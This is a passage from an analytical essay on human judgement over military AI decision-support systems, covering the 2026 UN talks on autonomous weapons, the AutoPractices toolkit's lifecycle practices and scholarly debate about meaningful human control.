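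### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be binding. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of armed conflict and restrict the rest. Most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider this an implicit requirement of existing law, while the United States regards it as useful guidance. If the first view is right, armies already have a legal duty close to the one Nadibaidze wants them to observe.

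According to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries at the weapons convention's review conference in November 2026 wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members, who decide by consensus, agreed on 21 November to two more years of talks to develop new rules, but left open whether those rules would be binding.

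Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the conference's last night, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to act elsewhere, but the conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, told reporters that the deal was a significant achievement. Nadibaidze's prediction has held so far, though some states could still go to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as others did over landmines and cluster munitions.

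Talks on military AI more broadly are at a much earlier stage. In AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, a contribution to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on the subject, Bode, Nadibaidze and their team wrote that the debate on decision support was still under-developed, especially among governments at the UN. They argued that when the human role becomes a "box-checking" exercise, the software in effect plays an autonomous role.

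The team asked the General Assembly's disarmament committee to focus on decision support. They also wanted states and others to map problematic practices as well as good ones, and to develop operational standards from the bottom up alongside top-down rules. The mapping would probably be the most useful of these steps and the hardest to carry out, since armies have little reason to publicise their failures and can usually classify them.

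In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI. The first took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed both Maven and decision support more broadly. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. The United States did not attend, Russia rejected any binding measure, and participants broadly agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly that autumn. The meeting gave decision support some of the attention AutoNorms had asked for but produced no mandate to negotiate rules.

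## Exercising human judgement in each context

Bode (2026) told delegates at the Geneva meeting that the "simple presence" of people when armed forces use AI does not guarantee human judgement. Bode and Nadibaidze want the people who work with a system to have the knowledge, time and authority to judge its output in each context.

Stanislav Petrov is a familiar example of someone who met these conditions. In 1983, a Soviet computer system reported an apparent US missile launch, and Petrov, the officer who received the warning, judged it false and did not alert his superiors. He knew enough to doubt the system, had a little time to think, and held a post in which his decision counted. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop presumably imagine someone like him.

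### Concerns across the lifecycle

In their 2025 article, Bode and colleagues argue that high-quality human agency cannot depend only on the "tail-end" of targeting, where somebody approves a strike. Armed forces have to build it in from before they develop a system until they review its use. The article sets out twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns at different stages. It mainly identifies questions that officials, engineers and officers will have to answer as governments try to put their principles into practice.

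Early decisions matter because they restrict later ones. An operator cannot pause a system if procurement officials bought one without a pause function. Conn and Bode (2025) object in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that debates about autonomous weapons usually start after an imagined system has done something wrong, and so overlook the human decisions that came before. An essay for the Hoover Institution makes the same point by comparing weapons to aviation, where investigators use logs after a crash to work out who was responsible for a faulty component or poor training.

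The essay also claims that humans have the most control during political decisions and early research. This is true of control over the system's general features, but the people who make those decisions know the least about any particular attack. A designer can decide how a screen should display old intelligence but can't know who will be inside a particular building two years later.

The stages also overlap. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) describes the lifecycle as a recursive process in which questions about agency and judgement arise throughout. Some systems go through what one AutoPractices participant called "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field, as they collect new data and developers retrain the underlying models. An officer's knowledge of such a system can therefore go out of date during a single deployment.

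### The AutoPractices toolkit

The AutoPractices Project drew the practices in its January 2026 toolkit from 49 people with political, ethical, technical, legal, military or civil society expertise. One of them was Jack Shanahan, the retired US general who first ran Project Maven.

The team began with a survey, open from October 2024 to March 2025, which asked participants to name activities that protect or damage human agency. The team also interviewed people, adapting the questions to each person's field. The researchers sorted the answers into eight themes and discussed them at two workshops, one online in May 2025 and one in Odense, Denmark, in June. The 21 people who attended the workshops then commented on a draft of the toolkit.

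The project produced 54 sets of practices. Most are arranged by nine stages of the lifecycle: pre-development; research and development; procurement; testing; training and the fitting of systems to their users; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review, reuse or retirement. Five sets apply throughout. Armed forces already follow many of these practices for other equipment, as the project acknowledges.

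The project also marks which elements of agency each set supports. It marks 42 of the 54 as helping people understand a system, 41 as helping them deliberate, and only 27 as helping them act in a way that affects its use. These counts are a crude measure, since one working override may matter more than several manuals, but they suggest that the participants had more ideas for informing people than for giving them the power to stop something.

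The toolkit ends with four main recommendations:

1. Set boundaries on a system's use early in the lifecycle.
2. Create channels for feedback and communication between people at different stages, especially users and developers.
3. Give priority to education and training for everyone involved, including policymakers and testers.
4. Adopt concrete strategies for carrying out the practices.

For the last of these, the project suggests that a military take stock of its resources, compare its current practices with the toolkit, set its priorities and exchange experience with others.

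### Five practices in detail

**Limiting uses in advance.** Before development starts, officials define where, when and against what kinds of target a force may use the system. They record this in documents such as the "concept of operations", which describes the intended use. Developers record the limits of the training data, so nobody assumes that a system trained mainly in one region will work in another. Commanders then keep to the planned settings "to the extent possible", which is a large exception because wars spread to places nobody planned for. It would be safer if only a named senior officer could extend the limits, and had to give reasons.

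**Scaling human intervention to risk.** The project advises officials to classify what a system contributes to the use of force, such as sorting data or recommending a strike, and then decide how much risk they will accept. It treats that decision as partly political. The higher the risk, the more human intervention officials should require. Software that sorts requests for spare parts might need only spot checks. For software that nominates people for attack, a force could require two operators to review each name and compare it with intelligence from another source. Because users set the thresholds, two armies could follow this advice and end up with very different checks.

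**Capping the speed of decisions.** The toolkit includes limits on the overall speed of decision-making, ways to slow a system down, and "tactical patience". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on a hearing in Washington that September. A cap could set a minimum time per target or a maximum number of targets per officer per hour. The maximum is probably better, because an officer can meet a minimum time just by waiting. No single cap would suit both a planned strike on a building and defence against an incoming missile. Of the five practices, this one conflicts most directly with the reason many armies want the software, which is to make decisions faster.

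**Training people to question outputs.** Personnel repeatedly practise checking the software's output against other evidence. The exercises include situations the system was built for, ambiguous cases and outright failures. Trainers also cover automation bias and its opposite, undue distrust of the software. The project considers this training particularly vital for senior decision-makers, and expects it to reduce these problems but accepts that it may not eliminate them.

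**Logging decisions.** Units document the targeting process, in more detail for riskier systems. The toolkit compares part of this record to an aircraft's "black box", although the data could be stored remotely and should include what the people involved saw. Afterwards, a panel of military, legal, technical and other experts compares the results with the original risk assessment and decides whether to keep, update, pause or withdraw the system. The project warns that documentation doesn't reduce risk by itself. Officers who expect to be punished for admitting doubt will leave it out of the log.

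### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a decision support system recommends a strike on a warehouse at the edge of a town. An armed group stored rockets there eight months ago, which the software correctly inferred from satellite images, intercepted calls and the movements of lorries. The group has since left, and a relief organisation now shelters displaced families there. Its lorries arrive at night, as the group's did, and the software counts them as further evidence. An analyst must decide whether to pass the recommendation to a commander.

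To *understand* the recommendation, the analyst has to see that most of the evidence is eight months old and know that displaced people have moved into the area. The toolkit calls for screens that show the data points behind a target. If the screen also showed their dates, the analyst could notice how old the evidence is. A limit set in advance would help more. If the force had barred the software from recommending buildings without recent evidence of military use beyond traffic alone, the software would have flagged the warehouse only for further investigation.

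Suppose there is no such limit, but the analyst notices the dates. To *deliberate*, the analyst needs time to find out whose lorries these are. Capping the number of targets per hour would give the analyst that time. The force could also classify strikes on buildings in inhabited areas as high-risk and require a second reviewer and a source independent of the software. An analyst who has trained on cases where a suspicious pattern had an innocent explanation is also more likely to look for one.

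The analyst concludes that there are probably civilians inside. To *act*, the analyst must be able to suspend the target in every linked system, since rejecting it on one screen achieves little if another program has already sent the coordinates to the people planning strikes. An override function helps with this, but the commander must also accept the objection. That depends on rank, orders and what happened to the last analyst who objected, so the project strongly emphasises a culture of honest feedback. Logging the decision could stop the software from recommending the same warehouse to the next shift and help its developers see that lorry traffic had caused the error.

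Even with these practices, an analyst who understands the software perfectly may approve the strike if nobody in the force knows about the families or can check. The rules would then have to make missing information a reason to wait. The outdated intelligence reported after the strike on the school in Minab suggests this problem is realistic.

### Judgement before use and during use

Nathan Wood (2026), who took part in the AutoPractices Project, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control a weapon that nobody supervises after its launch. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. Whoever deploys it can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out, and can set it to attack only when several sensors indicate a target. Wood calls such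 a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a choice that a competent person made knowing the risks.

Wood's main example of a "will-offloading" system is decision support, where people may let a recommendation replace their own judgement, partly because they see it first and it frames everything they consider afterwards. On this view, a fully autonomous weapon can be under better human control than software that leaves the decision on every strike to a person. Wood accepts that good design and training can make decision support less harmful.

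Wood therefore agrees with Bode and Nadibaidze that a human's presence is weak evidence of human control, and the toolkit cites his article on setting operational limits. They disagree about whether people can make all the necessary judgements before using a system. That seems to depend on how fast the relevant facts change. A ship's crew on the open sea may be able to decide in advance which incoming missiles its defences should shoot down. But limits that made sense when the warehouse was full of rockets would not protect the families who moved in later.

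Wood could reply that the force should have set narrower limits, and that people who ignore a known risk have control but use it negligently. This is a reasonable account of blame, but to prevent the strike, somebody still has to learn that the families are there. He also assumes good faith and excludes systems that keep learning in the field.

His point about the order of information suggests that analysts could write down their own assessment before they see the software's, a practice that is not among the 54. This would take time and would not work where software has already chosen which intelligence they read, but it would make it easier to tell whether they had formed their own view.

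A later stage of the underwater-vehicle scenario from the AutoPractices workshops shows how hard it can be to divide judgement between designers and users. The swarm finds an object it can't identify and asks its operator, who recognises it as harmless. In one design, the operator can tell the swarm to treat all such objects as harmless, and it stops asking about them. In the other, the operator can log only this object, and any wider change must be tested first. The first design gives the operator more influence over the system, but it also turns a judgement about one object in one place into a rule for every later situation, which takes a decision away from the next operator.

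In Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), Jessica Dorsey and Zena Assaad, who also took part in the project, argue that the difficulty with decision support systems lies less in their design than in how forces use them in targeting, where the volume of output affects speed and scale.

In her Geneva remarks, Bode gave this stage more attention than it gets in the toolkit's main recommendations. She called for consistent documentation to communicate knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command. She also added "contestation" to feedback and communication, meaning that people who use a system should be able to check its output against other sources and challenge it. Contestation addresses the ability to act, which the toolkit covers least. In her notes, Bode doesn't specify who must answer a challenge or whether a strike has to wait for the answer.

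### Different human roles

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2025) observes that most proposals for managing the risks of AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgement. Davidovic argues that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control.

The toolkit partly does this by naming the groups likely to be involved at each stage and recommending a guide to people's roles. But it sorts the practices mainly by when they happen, and its term "human intervention" covers activities as different as checking a source, slowing a system down and switching it off. In the warehouse case, an analyst checks the facts, a lawyer may advise on the expected civilian harm, and a commander decides whether to attack. They need different information, and a delay that helps the analyst may leave the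 lawyer with only a few minutes. If each of them assumes that another has checked the dates, the three may provide less protection than one person would. A finer taxonomy would make one of them responsible for that check.

### Whether moral judgement can survive

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), the political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool under human direction. In her account, AI-enabled weapons leave operators less room for moral agency by limiting what they can take in, what they can know and how long they have. Operators also begin to reason in the system's terms of speed and efficiency. An analyst might stop asking whether it is right to attack a warehouse and ask only whether it fits the pattern of a rocket store.

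Nadibaidze and Bode share much of this view, since they also deny that the tools are neutral, but they conclude more hopefully that if daily practice can weaken people's judgement, better practice should be able to strengthen it. Schwarz gives reason to doubt that this can happen in a system a military bought for its speed. But the officials who stopped the operation against the Chinese ship did exercise judgement, so it would be too strong to claim that judgement cannot survive at all. The more modest claim that people raise fewer moral objections the longer they work with such software is plausible and testable.

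In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026), Schwarz extended the criticism to work on the lifecycle. Schwarz considers this work important but objects that most of it is about legal compliance and that lawful acts are not always ethical. The toolkit is less open to this objection than a legal checklist would be, because it includes ethicists in testing, allows testing to end in a decision not to deploy, and has political leaders consider whether AI makes them more willing to use force.

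Schwarz also wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. The toolkit offers much less help with that question. An army could apply all 54 sets of practices to each target and still use AI to attack many more targets than before.

### Evidence for the toolkit

No government has to follow the toolkit, and the project does not cover capacity building, which poorer militaries would need. A more basic weakness is that nobody has yet shown that the full set of practices works. The project collected knowledgeable people's views on what would help but did not measure whether units that follow the advice catch more errors. Some of the advice, such as independent testing, is plausible without a new experiment. But a military that can adopt only five of the practices has little basis for choosing among them.

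The project finds signs of a consensus in its participants' shared conclusions. These are weak evidence of wider agreement, because the project selected participants for their expertise and asked them how to ensure human agency, a question that assumes it should be ensured. The people who reviewed the draft had also helped shape it.

Most responses concerned the early stages of the lifecycle. The AutoPractices Project takes this as a sign of how important those stages are, but it may also reflect the survey, which listed nine stages for participants to consider, six of them before operational use. The project's participants wanted both early limits and judgement in the moment, which is a reason not to treat the first as Wood's position and the second as the project's.

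Participants also warned that personnel might tick off legal and ethical checklists just to get a system delivered. The logs the toolkit recommends could help detect this. If officers reject fewer recommendations each month while later reviews find as many bad ones as before, their judgement is probably weakening, even if everyone follows the procedures. To find out, armed forces would have to keep complete records and let people outside the unit examine them.
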